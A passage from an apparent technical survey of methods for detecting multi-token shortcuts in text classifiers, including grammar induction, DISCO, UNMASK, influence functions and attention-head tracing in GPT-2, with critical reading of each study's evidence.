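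Trees are most likely to miss shortcuts whose parts have no effect on their own. For example, if the output is high when exactly one of two words is visible, the pair has a large coefficient, but the coefficient for each individual word is zero. A tree then gains nothing by splitting on either word first. Butler and colleagues show that such cases are uncommon in their samples, but those samples did not contain planted shortcuts.

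### Masked text and the assumption of few interactions

All these methods except contextual decomposition and the gradient methods depend on how the model responds to text with words deleted or hidden. Deleting even one word can cause problems by making the input unfamiliar to the model, and a random mask hides about half the text. Sun raises the same concern about tests that hide words to measure faithfulness. The accuracy figures for SPEX can't show whether this is a problem, because they also come from masked texts.

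Tsang and colleagues reply that a meaningless token such as an underscore is unlikely to form special interactions with real words. They tested a consequence of this by adding more partly masked versions of each text to Archipelago's pair test, and the top pairs changed little. This is reassuring about the choice of masks, but all the added versions also contained underscores, so it doesn't show how the classifier would treat natural text. Chen and colleagues mention filling the gaps with words drawn from the dataset, but they used padding because drawing words takes much more computation.

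Kang and colleagues accept that SPEX can fail if many interactions matter. As evidence that this is rare, they show that short formulas predict well. For reviews of 128 to 255 words, SPEX used an average of 114 coefficients and explained 82% of the variation. But the unexplained share grew with review length and could include many small interactions.

Even a simple rule can have many small coefficients. A rule that needs ten tokens spreads its effect over 1,024 sets, each with a coefficient of about 0.001. Redundant cues cause a similar problem. If any one of a dozen words is enough for a negative label, a random mask hides all twelve only once in 4,096 runs. The output would hardly ever change, so SPEX would have almost no variation to explain.

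### Groups, single texts and the whole dataset

Choosing the units in advance can also hide a shortcut. If a developer scores whole sentences, the scores don't separate a rating from the rest of its sentence. Boyle and colleagues criticise automatic methods for using fixed units. They answer the same objection to user-chosen groups with the fidelity score, which lets users compare groupings. But a sentence that contains "3 out of 10" could get a high fidelity score, because removing the sentence removes the rating too and changes the prediction. SPEX searches for sets itself, but someone still has to decide whether it masks words or sentences.

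All these methods also explain one text at a time. If SPEX finds that "never" and "fails" interact in one review, the developer doesn't know whether the classifier treats them the same way in other reviews. Applying SPEX to 25,000 reviews of 200 words would take about 790 million runs of the classifier, and ProxySPEX would still need tens of millions. Kang and colleagues present their explanations as specific to each input and acknowledge that reading interactions by hand can be slow.

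Contextual decomposition gives each interaction a vector as well as a score. Murdoch and colleagues averaged these vectors over the dataset to see which phrases the LSTM treated alike. The nearest neighbours of "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails", so the LSTM seemed to have learned something general about negated criticism. A developer could use the same method to find groups of similar phrases, but would still have to work out what the phrases have in common and test that pattern on new texts.

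## Writing shortcuts as rules and testing them on the model

On the third view, a developer should start with the pattern instead of a single text. A classifier learns a shortcut from thousands of examples, so the developer should write the shortcut as a rule about all of them, such as "a review with a rating of 4/10 or lower is negative". In seconds, a computer can search 25,000 reviews and find how many match the rule, how many of those are negative, and which ones are exceptions. The exceptions are the most useful for debugging because the rule gives them the wrong label, so the developer can see whether the classifier follows the rule or gets the right answer.

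A rule can also describe patterns that a token score leaves out. "The word 'not' comes directly before 'bad'" specifies order and adjacency, and "more than half of the hypothesis's words are in the premise" describes an overlap that no single token has. Researchers can measure how closely a rule's pattern goes with a label. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, object that gradient methods lack this measure and give only qualitative hints about individual predictions.

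However, a rule that fits the data may not be the one the classifier learned, as in the experiment with stars and moons. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes a similar test on text. Researchers fine-tuned a language model to tell code from prose, but all the training code was in Spanish and all the training prose was in English. When they gave the model Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language. So a developer who finds a rule in the data still has to test it on the classifier.

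### Learning the grammar of a dataset

Friedman and colleagues find rules by learning a grammar from the dataset. A context-free grammar builds a sentence by replacing symbols step by step. It might replace a sentence symbol with a subject and an action, then the subject with "a man" and the action with "is sleeping". Each replacement has a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities to make the sentences in the dataset as likely as possible. The learned grammar has 96 symbols, which have numbers instead of names because the training data doesn't label subjects or verbs.

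For pairs of sentences, the method uses a synchronous grammar, which builds both sentences with one tree. Each leaf of the tree pairs a word from the premise with a word from the hypothesis, such as man/woman, or pairs a word from either sentence with nothing if it has no counterpart in the other. The tree therefore shows which words play the same role in the two sentences.

The computer finds the most likely tree for every training example and lists all the branches that reach down to actual words. It then ranks the branches by their mutual information with the label:

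$$I(Z;Y) = \sum_{z \in \{0,1\}} \sum_{y} p(y,z) \log \frac{p(y,z)}{p(y)\,p(z)}$$

Here $Z$ is 1 if the branch occurs in an example's tree and 0 if it doesn't, and $Y$ is the label. The measure is high for branches that are common and closely tied to a label, so a phrase that occurs in only two reviews ranks low even if both are negative. Finally, the method groups the top branches by the symbol they grow from and by their most common label, so variants of a pattern appear together.

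In IMDB, one symbol generated ratings in many forms, including "4/10", "3 out of 10", "my grade: D" and half a star out of four. The low ratings at the top of its list occurred in 429 reviews, 96.8% of them negative. These branches preserve the order of the tokens, unlike the groups of top tokens that Ebert and colleagues found, so a developer can see that the tokens form a rating without reading the reviews. Other symbols generated names, such as Steven Seagal in negative reviews and James Stewart in positive ones, and running times, which negative reviews mentioned almost three times as often as positive ones. These findings describe only the dataset, since the classifiers were tested only on SNLI and the question pairs of QQP.

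The patterns in SNLI seem to reflect how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. For a contradiction, they often replaced the subject with its opposite, such as "man" with "woman" or "dog" with "cat". This pattern occurred in 1,235 training pairs, and 91.1% of them were contradictions. For a neutral hypothesis, the workers often added an adjective such as "tall" or "sad".

### How BERT handles the exceptions

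Friedman and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on both datasets. They divided the validation pairs that matched each pattern into supporting examples, which have the pattern's usual label, and counter-examples, which don't. When the subjects were opposites, BERT got 96.9% of the supporting examples right but only 61.5% of the counter-examples. RoBERTa got 97.3% and 76.9%. BERT did worse on the counter-examples for 17 of the 18 patterns.

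This suggests that BERT follows the patterns, but the counter-examples may be harder for other reasons, such as unusual wording or wrong labels. The 61.5% also probably comes from fewer than 30 pairs, because only 108 of the 1,235 training pairs with opposite subjects were counter-examples, and the validation set was a quarter of the size of the training set.

A stronger test is to edit pairs that BERT labelled correctly so that they match a pattern but should not get its usual label. The table gives the share of pairs for which BERT gave the pattern's label to at least one edited version. Some pairs had several edited versions, so the error rate for a single edit would be lower.

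| Edit to the hypothesis | Example | Correct label | Pattern's label | BERT's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broader word for the subject | "man" becomes "person" | Neutral or contradiction, as before | Entailment | 21.8% |
| Opposite adjective on a different noun | Black dogs in the premise, a "white ball" in the hypothesis | Neutral | Contradiction | 71.1% |
| Extra adjective on the subject | "man" becomes "sad man" | Contradiction, as before | Neutral | 45.6% |

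Friedman and colleagues looked more closely at opposite adjectives by writing a few pairs by hand. These are three from one set:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| a dog running down a white path | a dog running down a path | Entailment | Entailment |
| a dog running down a path | a black dog running down a path | Neutral | Neutral |
| a dog running down a white path | a black dog running down a path | Neutral | Contradiction |

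BERT did not predict a contradiction when only one of the colours was present, but it did when both were, even though they described different things. The test used ten such sets, each with four control pairs and one test pair. BERT got all 40 controls right and nine of the ten test pairs wrong, each time predicting a contradiction. Ten sets is a small sample, but the result is unusually direct evidence of a natural shortcut that needs two words, because the controls include each word without the other.

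A token ranking could hardly have shown this. At best, it would put "white" and "black" at the top for the last pair, but it should do the same for a white dog and a black dog, where the colours do contradict each other.

### Aligned words and highlighted words

The grammar's main advantage over a list of word pairs is that it records which words correspond. Friedman and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing three versions of the opposite-subject rule. All three versions cover the same opposites, and the table uses "man" and "woman" as the example.

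| Rule | Matching pairs | Contradictions | BERT on contradictions | BERT on other matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "man" corresponds to "woman" | 1,235 | 91% | 96.9% | 61.5% |
| "man" in the premise, "woman" in the hypothesis | 3,299 | 66% | 95.5% | 81.1% |
| "woman" in the hypothesis | 28,372 | 36% | 88.2% | 84.2% |

Each simplification makes the rule match more pairs but predict less accurately. The single-word rule is barely better than chance (about 33%). BERT's errors fit the aligned rule best, which suggests that the model makes some use of the words' roles. In QQP, the aligned rules and the plain word pairs gave nearly the same results, so the extra structure isn't always worth adding.

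Friedman and colleagues also compared their trees with token scores on two SNLI pairs that BERT had misclassified. They scored each token by the length of its Integrated Gradients vector and highlighted the five highest-scoring tokens. The highlights marked individual words but not how they were connected. The tree pointed to a prepositional phrase found in only one of the two sentences, and when the researchers deleted that phrase, BERT predicted the right label.

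The comparison illustrates the difference well, but it covers only two examples, and the researchers don't report what happens when they delete the highlighted words. They acknowledge that a fair comparison is difficult because attribution methods don't produce explicit rules.

Parsing with the grammar is also slow. Parsing time grows with the cube of each sentence's length, so doubling both lengths makes it 64 times as long. Friedman and colleagues therefore used only pairs whose lengths multiplied to less than 225, which excluded about 20% of SNLI and 30% of QQP. A 100-word passage with a 20-word question would take about 700 times as long as a pair at that limit. Building both sentences with one tree also works best when they have a similar structure, as in SNLI.

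### Testing phrases in neutral contexts

Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024), in *DISCO*, handle longer texts by looking only for phrases. Their method, DISCO, collects word sequences that occur often in the training data. It then measures how closely each sequence $s$ goes with a label $y$:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(s; y) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(y \mid s)}{P(y)}}{-\log P(s, y)}$$

The result is 1 if the sequence and the label always occur together, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they never occur together. DISCO uses the labels the classifier predicts instead of the correct ones. A good classifier's predictions mostly match the correct labels on its own training data, so using them probably changes the result only slightly.

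The last step tests each candidate phrase on the classifier. Suppose that every book review in the training data is positive, and "this book" is a candidate. DISCO puts the phrase into contexts from the training data for which the classifier gives both labels a probability near 0.5. If the average probability of "positive" rises above 0.7, DISCO keeps the rule that "this book" means positive.

This shows that the phrase can affect the classifier, but neutral contexts make weak cues look important. A phrase that raises the logit by 0.85 raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.7, which is enough to pass. In a clearly negative review, the same phrase would lower the probability of "negative" only from 0.95 to 0.89. The combined texts can also be odd. One of the tests for "because he's", which BERT treated as negative, begins "while because he's laughing at the movie". A classifier's response to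 such a sentence may not reflect how it treats ordinary reviews.

The test also removed few candidates on some datasets. On MultiRC, a collection of reading comprehension questions, 127 of 130 candidates passed, compared with 17 of 67 on SST-2.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether DISCO finds known shortcuts by planting eight phrases in each of four datasets. Most were unusual sequences such as "ten nine eight seven", placed at the start of a text. The researchers varied the share of training texts that contained a planted phrase (20% or 80%) and how often the phrase came with its usual label (60% or 90%). The table shows how many of the eight phrases DISCO recovered.

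| Dataset | 90% same label, in 80% of texts | 90%, in 20% | 60%, in 80% | 60%, in 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies (film reviews) | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| SST-2 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| CLIMATE-FEVER (climate claims and evidence) | 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

DISCO recovered most phrases when they were good predictors of the label, but natural shortcuts are unlikely to appear in 80% of the texts. The low numbers on the right are hard to interpret because a phrase that comes with one label only 60% of the time is a weak cue. The classifier may not have learned it, in which case leaving it out was correct.

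The test also doesn't show that the classifier used whole phrases. The words in "ike hurricane october precipitation" always appeared together, so the classifier could have learned "ike" alone. DISCO keeps the whole phrase in place during its check, so it would report the same rule either way. On Movies, it considered only phrases of at least four words, so a one-word shortcut like a director's name could appear only as part of a longer phrase. The method allows gaps between words in theory, but all the experiments used consecutive words, so they could not have found a pair of tokens up to 50 words apart, like those Bastings and colleagues planted.

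Zhang and colleagues also compared their rules with LIME's token scores, using a measure that equals 1 when the words in the rule have the highest scores. The averages for BERT were between 0.84 and 0.91. LIME could agree this closely with a two-word rule and still miss one of its words. In their worked example, such a rule gets 0.89 even though one of its words has the lowest score in the text.

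Finally, four machine learning developers judged whether each rule was a bad reason for a prediction. They agreed completely on the rules from MultiRC, which included punctuation and the phrase "of the world trade center". They agreed no more often than chance on the rules that an LSTM had learned from SST-2, even though rules such as "n't" meaning negative are easy to read.

### Turning token scores into rules

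Token scores can also supply the candidate rules. *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues, 2023) scores a text's tokens with Integrated Gradients and masks them one at a time, starting with the lowest score, until the predicted label changes. The tokens that remained just before the change become the rule. For example, a negative review might shrink to "don't" and "like".

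They then look for the rule's tokens in a dataset from another source. They call the rule a shortcut if it meets three conditions:

- The classifier gives the rule's label to more than half of the matching texts in the new dataset.
- More than 70% of its predictions of that label are right on matching texts in the original dataset.
- Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, is more than 5 points lower on the matching texts than on the new dataset as a whole.

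This method found familiar cues in a RoBERTa classifier trained on MNLI, such as "never" in the hypothesis for contradiction. It also found one that Haraguchi and colleagues had not seen reported, "is" with "always" in the hypothesis for neutral. The classifier labelled 60.8% of the matching pairs in the new dataset as neutral, and its F1 score on them was 5.2 points lower than usual, so the rule only just qualified. The researchers don't report results for "always" alone, and "is" is so common that it may add little to the rule.

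Haraguchi and colleagues' method gives developers a short combination of words to test, which a ranking doesn't. But it depends on Integrated Gradients to decide which tokens to mask first, and Bastings and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients often missed one token of a pair in BERT. If masking never changes the label, the method returns the last token left. Haraguchi and colleagues also acknowledge that it can't find abstract patterns such as word overlap.

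### Rules written by a language model

Ravuru and Srivastava avoid both limits by having a language model write each rule as a line of Python that returns true or false for any text. Such a rule can count words, compare lengths, or measure the overlap between two sentences. Their pipeline, UNMASK, has five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and suggests up to five patterns per batch. On MNLI, it suggested 625.
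2. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty code. After the pipeline removes duplicates, 172 rules remain.
3. A statistical test looks for an association between each rule and a label in one part of the data, then repeats the test on another part. The ten best rules continue.
4. The pipeline checks whether the classifier predicts a rule's label too often on texts that match the rule but have a different correct label.
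5. GPT-4o edits matching texts so that the rule no longer applies but the correct label stays the same. The code checks the first condition, and Qwen3-32B judges the second. If the classifier's probability for the rule's label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, the pipeline counts the rule as confirmed.

All ten MNLI rules passed the fourth step on both BERT and RoBERTa, but the edits confirmed nine on BERT and only six on RoBERTa. This difference is the best reason to include the last step, because the training data statistics are the same for both models.

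The nine confirmed rules represent fewer than nine separate shortcuts, and none depends on word order. Three measure word overlap in slightly different ways, one compares sentence lengths, and the other five involve negations or absolute words such as "never" and "always".

The search may also miss rare cues. A phrase in 1% of the examples would appear, on average, in fewer than one of the 40 examples in a batch, and the instructions limit GPT-4o to suggesting patterns that recur.

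### The rule with the highest odds ratio

One rule failed on both models even though it had the highest odds ratio of the ten, 10.01. It predicts a contradiction when the premise contains "always", "all" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never", "none" or "no". Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it.

That conclusion is right in general, but this rule is weak evidence for it. Judging from the reported percentages, only about six pairs in the validation part matched the rule, and five of them were contradictions. The odds of a contradiction were 5 to 1 among those six and about 1 to 2 among the rest, a ratio of 10. One more matching pair that wasn't a contradiction would have cut that ratio roughly in half.

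The edits don't settle whether BERT uses this rule either. They produced only 27 usable pairs, and BERT's probability of "contradiction" fell by 7.4 points on average, slightly more than for two of the confirmed rules. The fall wasn't statistically significant, but Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size. BERT did respond to a broader rule that covers almost all the same pairs. That rule requires absolute words in both sentences, with a negative one in only one of them, and BERT's probability fell by a significant 10.1 points when edits removed the pattern. It is safer to call the narrower rule unconfirmed than to say that BERT doesn't use it.

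The evidence about RoBERTa is stronger for one of the other three rules it did not share with BERT, which pairs words like "was" in the premise with "no" in the hypothesis. Across 78 edited pairs, RoBERTa's probability hardly changed, while BERT's fell by about 7 points.

### Edits that change more than the cue

An edit can lower the probability for reasons unrelated to the rule. A reviewer checked 50 of the accepted edits to MNLI pairs and found five where the correct label had arguably changed, for example because "never" had become "rarely". Suppose one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and BERT correctly lowered the probability of contradiction by 70 percentage points each time. The average would then fall by 7 points even if BERT used no shortcut.

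This probably doesn't explain most of the results. All five cases were borderline, and RoBERTa was tested on the same edits as BERT. If the edits for "was" and "no" had often changed the meaning, RoBERTa's predictions should have changed too, since it is generally the more accurate model.

A bigger problem is that the pipeline usually removes several patterns at once. In an example about temples in Nepal, one edit removed four overlapping patterns, so the change in probability counted as evidence for all four rules. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the measured effect is an upper limit on what each pattern contributes.

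One rule concerned interjections in CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or harmless. BERT's probability of "toxic" fell by 24 points when edits removed interjections along with other cues, but the effect was no longer significant when edits removed only the interjections.

For the same reason, confirming a rule with two conditions doesn't show that the classifier needs both. An edit that breaks the rule may remove the one word that affects the classifier's output. To test the combination, a developer would need texts with each word alone, like the control pairs that Friedman and colleagues wrote about the dogs. UNMASK could generate such texts by having GPT-4o remove one condition at a time and using code to check the result.

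The edits also don't show whether a confirmed rule is a mistake. The largest effect in CivilComments, 67 points, came from insults like "idiot" and "stupid", which are reasonable evidence of toxicity.

### Rules compared with lists of single words

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested whether rules are more useful than single words for repairing a classifier. They retrained only BERT's last layer, on data that balanced each cue across the labels. Some comments in CivilComments mention one of eight identities, such as Christian or Black. Combining these identities with the two labels gives 16 groups, and worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group.

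Worst-group accuracy was 58.97% before the repair. It rose to 68.19% when the repair used single words chosen by their statistical association with the label and then by UNMASK's filter. With UNMASK's rules it rose to 71.84%, about the same as the 70.1% that earlier work reached using identity labels added by hand.

Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the advantage to rules that combine several conditions. But by their descriptions, most of the CivilComments rules are lists of related words, such as names of religions or ethnic groups, and any word on the list is enough to satisfy the rule. The ten words with the strongest associations were all insults. So the rules seem to have helped by grouping words into categories and by including identities, which the accuracy measure is also based on. We can learn little from this about words that matter only in combination.

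Single words did better with a different repair, product of experts. It trains a small model on the cues alone and combines its predictions with BERT's during training, so BERT gains less from learning the same cues. With this method, worst-group accuracy was 69.34% for single words without the filter and 65.96% for UNMASK's rules. Compared with the average of the simpler methods, the rules gave nearly the same average accuracy across the groups, but they made BERT more accurate on all eight harmless groups and less accurate on all eight toxic ones.

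HANS is a better test of multi-token rules, because no single word can express overlap. Product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 60.5% when it used single words, and to 63.8% when it used UNMASK's rules. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require rules about overlap. The extra 3 points from UNMASK's rules are uncertain, because the single-word result comes from one training run and the three runs with rules varied a lot.

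These comparisons used words chosen by counting, not by gradient scores, so they don't show how UNMASK would compare with a list of the tokens that Grad-L2 ranks highest.

### Patterns that are hard to write as code

UNMASK can't find a pattern, such as a topic or a writing style, that nobody can write as a fixed test on a text's words. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* reports shortcuts of this kind. The study used ChatGPT to tag texts by concept and found that models relied on a concept when it was associated with a label in the training data or in a prompt's examples. A developer could approximate a concept with a list of words, but the list would miss texts that express it in other ways.

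Menon and Srivastava's *DISCERN* expresses patterns in plain language instead of code. Two language models together write descriptions of the texts that a classifier tends to get wrong. Plain language can cover many more patterns than code can, but a person or another language model then has to decide which texts match each description.

Ravuru and Srivastava measured how reliably language models decide whether a text matches a pattern described in plain language, using ten simple patterns that a program could also check. Qwen3-32B agreed with the program 94% of the time overall, but only 85% of the time on patterns that combined conditions or included a negation. Gemini Flash agreed 71% of the time on those harder patterns. Multi-token shortcuts often combine conditions or include a negation, so a developer who tests them with plain-language descriptions would have to allow for many wrong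 matches.

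## Tracing shortcuts to training examples and attention heads

The best evidence for a shortcut may lie outside the text that the model is classifying. In HANS, McCoy and colleagues' test of word overlap, every word of a hypothesis also appears in its premise. A developer would learn very little from a highlight of the matching words, because it would cover most of the pair. In the training data, some pairs overlap and others don't. If the pairs that most affected a prediction nearly all overlap, the developer has a clue that the model relies on overlap, which no highlight of the test pair could give.

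A developer who knows which of the network's components carry a cue to the output can also test for a shortcut by switching them off and seeing whether the prediction changes. This avoids editing the text, which can change its meaning or remove several cues at once.

### Influence functions

The most direct way to measure the effect of a training example is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the predictions. For 10,000 examples, that would mean training 10,000 models. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the result without retraining. It has three steps:

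1. Compute the gradient of the training example's loss (the penalty for a wrong or unconfident answer) with respect to the model's parameters. This gives the direction in which the example pushes each parameter during training.
2. Estimate how far the parameters would move if the example counted slightly more. The other training examples resist the push, and the Hessian of the average loss measures how strongly.
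3. Combine this movement with the gradient of the loss for the prediction under study, which gives the change in the model's confidence.

In one formula, the influence of training example $i$ is

$$I_i = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\hat{y}}^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $H$ for the Hessian, $\mathcal{L}_i$ for the loss on the training example, and $\mathcal{L}_{\hat{y}}$ for the loss on the test text, measured against the label the model predicted. If the score is positive, the example supports the prediction, and removing it should lower the model's confidence. If it is negative, removing it should raise the confidence.

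The estimate is guaranteed to be accurate only if the loss is strictly convex, so that it has a single lowest point, and training has reached that point. BERT meets neither condition, so Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) checked the estimates by retraining in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*. They fine-tuned the last four layers of BERT on 10,000 examples, removed a tenth of the examples according to their influence on a prediction, and trained again. The table shows the average change in confidence, in percentage points.

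| Examples removed | Sentiment (SST-2) | Language inference (MNLI) |
|---|---|---|
| Most supportive | −6.0 | −11.6 |
| Most opposed | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Influence near zero | −1.3 | +1.0 |
| Random | −1.7 | +0.1 |

Removing the most supportive examples clearly had the expected effect, but removing the most opposed ones had a small effect. Each removal involved 1,000 examples, so the check doesn't show that the first five or ten on the list, which a developer would read, are ranked correctly.

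### Word overlap in the influential examples

Han and colleagues then looked at what the influential examples had in common. BERT correctly labelled the HANS pair "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and "The secretary encouraged the manager" as entailment. The training pairs that most supported this answer were on unrelated topics, such as "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". But in all of them the premise and hypothesis shared words, as they did in the pairs that most opposed the answer. Some also reversed the order of the phrases, as the test pair does.

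To measure this, they plotted the word overlap of every training pair against its influence and fitted a quadratic curve. The curve bends upward if overlap is high among both the most supportive and the most opposed pairs, and is flat if overlap is irrelevant. The average coefficient was 0.00328 for HANS pairs that BERT labelled as entailment and 0.00330 for those it labelled as non-entailment, compared with 0.00065 for 50 ordinary MNLI pairs.

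Han and colleagues take the first two figures to mean that BERT detected the overlap even when it gave the other answer. If so, a developer can't use the coefficient to tell whether overlap determined the answer. Another possible explanation is that training examples probably tend to influence predictions for texts that resemble them. Overlapping pairs resemble HANS pairs, so they might rank high even for a model that handled overlap properly. Han and colleagues acknowledge that finding a cue in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model exploited it. McCoy and colleagues found that a BERT trained with HANS-like examples no longer made these errors, so repeating the analysis on such a model would be a useful control.

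In another experiment, Han and colleagues set word overlap against negation by negating the hypotheses of HANS entailment pairs. For example, they changed "The lawyers saw the professor" to "The lawyers did not see the professor". The coefficient for overlap fell from 3.05 to 0.53, and the one for negation rose from −1.13 to 0.27. They conclude that the two cues compete. However, the edit also reduced the overlap, which may explain some of the fall in its coefficient. All five words of the original hypothesis are in its premise, but only four of the seven words in the negated version are.

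Han and colleagues also compared influential training examples with token scores and found that the two agreed on sentiment. Removing the token that most supported a prediction replaced about a third of the most influential examples, while removing a token with a middling score replaced a sixth. On language inference, contrary to what they expected, removing the token that most opposed the prediction had the largest effect. They suggest that token scores may be enough for sentiment but unsuitable for inference. However, they scored tokens by gradient times input, which found at most 59% of the planted single tokens in BERT when Bastings and colleagues tested it. The disagreement on inference may therefore partly reflect a poor scoring method.

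Influence functions are also slow. Scoring 10,000 training examples for one test text took about ten minutes on a graphics card, whereas token scores need only one backward pass.

### Highlighting tokens in training examples

Given a list of influential training examples, a developer still has to work out what made them influential. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) score the tokens in each training example by computing the gradient of the example's influence with respect to its token embeddings. This shows which tokens the influence depends on. If a classifier wrongly labels "yo man what's up" as toxic, the method might highlight "yo" in a training tweet labelled toxic.

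They found the training examples with a variant of influence functions and with a simple measure of similarity to the test text. To summarise many examples, they took the top token from each of the most and least influential ones and counted how often each token came up. They also tried an alternative that uses no token gradients, in which they trained a small classifier to tell the most influential examples from the least influential by their words, then listed the words with the largest weights.

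The table shows three tests on BERT. For the first, "dragon" was added to positive texts and "lizard" to negative texts in 30% of the SST-2 training data, and the test checked whether the planted word ranked first. The second checked whether a number from 1 to 10 was among the top five tokens for IMDB reviews containing a rating. The third used HANS pairs that BERT had wrongly labelled as entailment and checked whether the top token in the training pair appeared in both of that pair's sentences.

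| Method | Planted word | Rating | Overlapping word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, test text only | 12.1% | 64% | – |
| Integrated Gradients, test text only | 13.5% | 78% | – |
| Influence, all tokens equal | 0% | 0% | 32.0% |
| Influence and gradient | 50.6% | 98% | 37.9% |
| Influence and Integrated Gradients | 30.1% | 78% | 39.5% |
| Influence and word classifier | 67.0% | 48% | – |
| Similarity and gradient | 48.7% | 84% | 71.6% |
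| Similarity and Integrated Gradients | 46.8% | 53% | 80.9% |
| Similarity and word classifier | 99.0% | 99% | – |

Training examples helped in most cases, but the best results in the first two tests came from a method without token gradients.

The low scores for the test text in the first column may come from a poor way of turning gradients into scores. Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged the entries of each gradient vector to get scores with a sign, and Bastings and colleagues blame this choice for the results of 12% to 13%. But averaging is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since it still found 41% of the planted single tokens in Bastings and colleagues' tests on SST-2. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as the words used. BERT had seen "dragon" and "lizard" in pretraining, but Bastings and colleagues' tokens were new to it.

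The objection also applies to the methods that combine training examples with gradients, because they used averages too. They might do better with Grad-L2, but neither group tested this. If Grad-L2 can find 99% of single planted tokens in the text itself, training examples add little for shortcuts of that kind. There is less disagreement about cues beyond individual words, such as overlap. Bastings and colleagues repeat Han and colleagues' warning that token scores may be insufficient for these cues, unlike methods that trace training data.

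The overlap results are weaker than they look, however. The similarity measure retrieves training pairs that resemble HANS pairs. The retrieved pairs probably have a lot of overlap, so even a random token from one of them would often appear in both sentences. The table has a baseline of this kind only for influence functions, where token scores raised the figure from 32.0% to at most 39.5%.

A method gets credit on the rating test for finding only "10", so the test doesn't show that it found the whole phrase. While preparing the test, Pezeshkpour and colleagues changed the ratings in 100 reviews to measure how often a rating overrides the rest of a review, which Ross and colleagues' edits could not show. Removing the rating flipped 9% of BERT's predictions, and subtracting it from 10 flipped 34%. Replacing it with 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones flipped 38%. This BERT, trained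 on 5,000 reviews, therefore relied heavily on ratings, but the rating alone usually did not determine the label.

### Phrases and question patterns

Token scores on training examples can split phrases, just as they do on test texts. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues applied their method to tweets that a hate speech classifier had mislabelled, the top tokens included "white" and "trash", which they describe as surprising cues. The two words may well come from the insult "white trash", which is a reasonable sign of an offensive tweet. Masking each word separately flipped 33% of predictions for "white" and 5% for "trash", but they don't report masking the phrase.

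Reading whole training examples worked better for a longer pattern. In BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, BERT mislabelled some questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?" The most influential training examples often had the same form. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues reworded these questions as "Is X and Y the same?", which should not change any answer, 10% of BERT's answers flipped. When they reworded them as "Is X different from Y?", which should reverse every answer, only 23% flipped. This suggests that BERT was not processing the question properly. The problem is not a shortcut in the usual sense, because the form of the question was not associated with a particular answer in the data.

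They also asked nine graduate students to find planted cues by studying ten misclassified IMDB reviews at a time. The students could type in their own texts to test their ideas. They identified 47.0% of the cues with highlighted training examples, 31.6% with Integrated Gradients on the review, and 3.7% with training examples that had no highlights. Most students given unhighlighted examples soon gave up. The cues were all single words, such as "cinematic" or "Emily", so the study doesn't show whether highlights in training examples help people recognise combinations of words. Integrated Gradients also used averaging here, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

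Pezeshkpour and colleagues think the biggest drawback of their approach is that it needs a good validation set. The developer has to start from predictions that the shortcut affected, and a random sample may contain few of them.

### Following an actor's name through GPT-2

In the other version of the fourth view, researchers look inside the network. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, each with its own attention weights. Eshuijs and colleagues looked for the heads that carry a shortcut in GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads.

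The planted shortcut was an actor's name in two-sentence extracts from IMDB reviews. One arbitrarily chosen actor, such as Morgan Freeman, appeared only in positive extracts, and another, such as Adam Sandler, only in negative ones. When only 0.3% of the training extracts contained a planted name, replacing the original names in positive reviews with the actor from the negative extracts lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%. Replacing the names in negative reviews with the actor from the positive extracts lowered accuracy from 70% to 33%. When 1% of the extracts contained a planted name, the model mislabeled nearly every review with the misleading name.

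To find the components responsible for the shortcut, Eshuijs and colleagues ran GPT-2 on a positive review with the bad actor's name, then on the same review with a random name, and stored every component's output from the second run. They then repeated the first run, replacing one component's output at a time with its stored value, and measured the change in the difference between the two labels' logits. The three attention heads with the largest effect, which they call Label Heads, were in the last two layers.

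Further back, the path runs mainly through the first layer's MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. The MLP seems to add information about the actor to the name's vector. The Label Heads then move this information to the last token of the prompt, where GPT-2 predicts the label. Copying just this pathway's values into a review with a random name lowered accuracy by 11 points, compared with 19.5 points for the bad actor's name itself, so the pathway accounts for a little more than half of the effect.

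Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 reaches a decision before it has processed the whole review. "Before" refers to the position in the text, since the Label Heads are near the end of the network. GPT-2 is a decoder-only model, so if the vector for "Sandler" favours the negative label, it does so regardless of how the review continues. "Decision" is a little strong, because GPT-2 still combines this evidence with evidence from other tokens, and it labelled about half of the positive reviews correctly despite the bad actor's name.

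### From heads back to token scores

Eshuijs and colleagues turned this finding into a method called head-based token attribution (HTA). It first selects the heads whose output favours one label over the other by more than a threshold. It then divides each head's output among the tokens:

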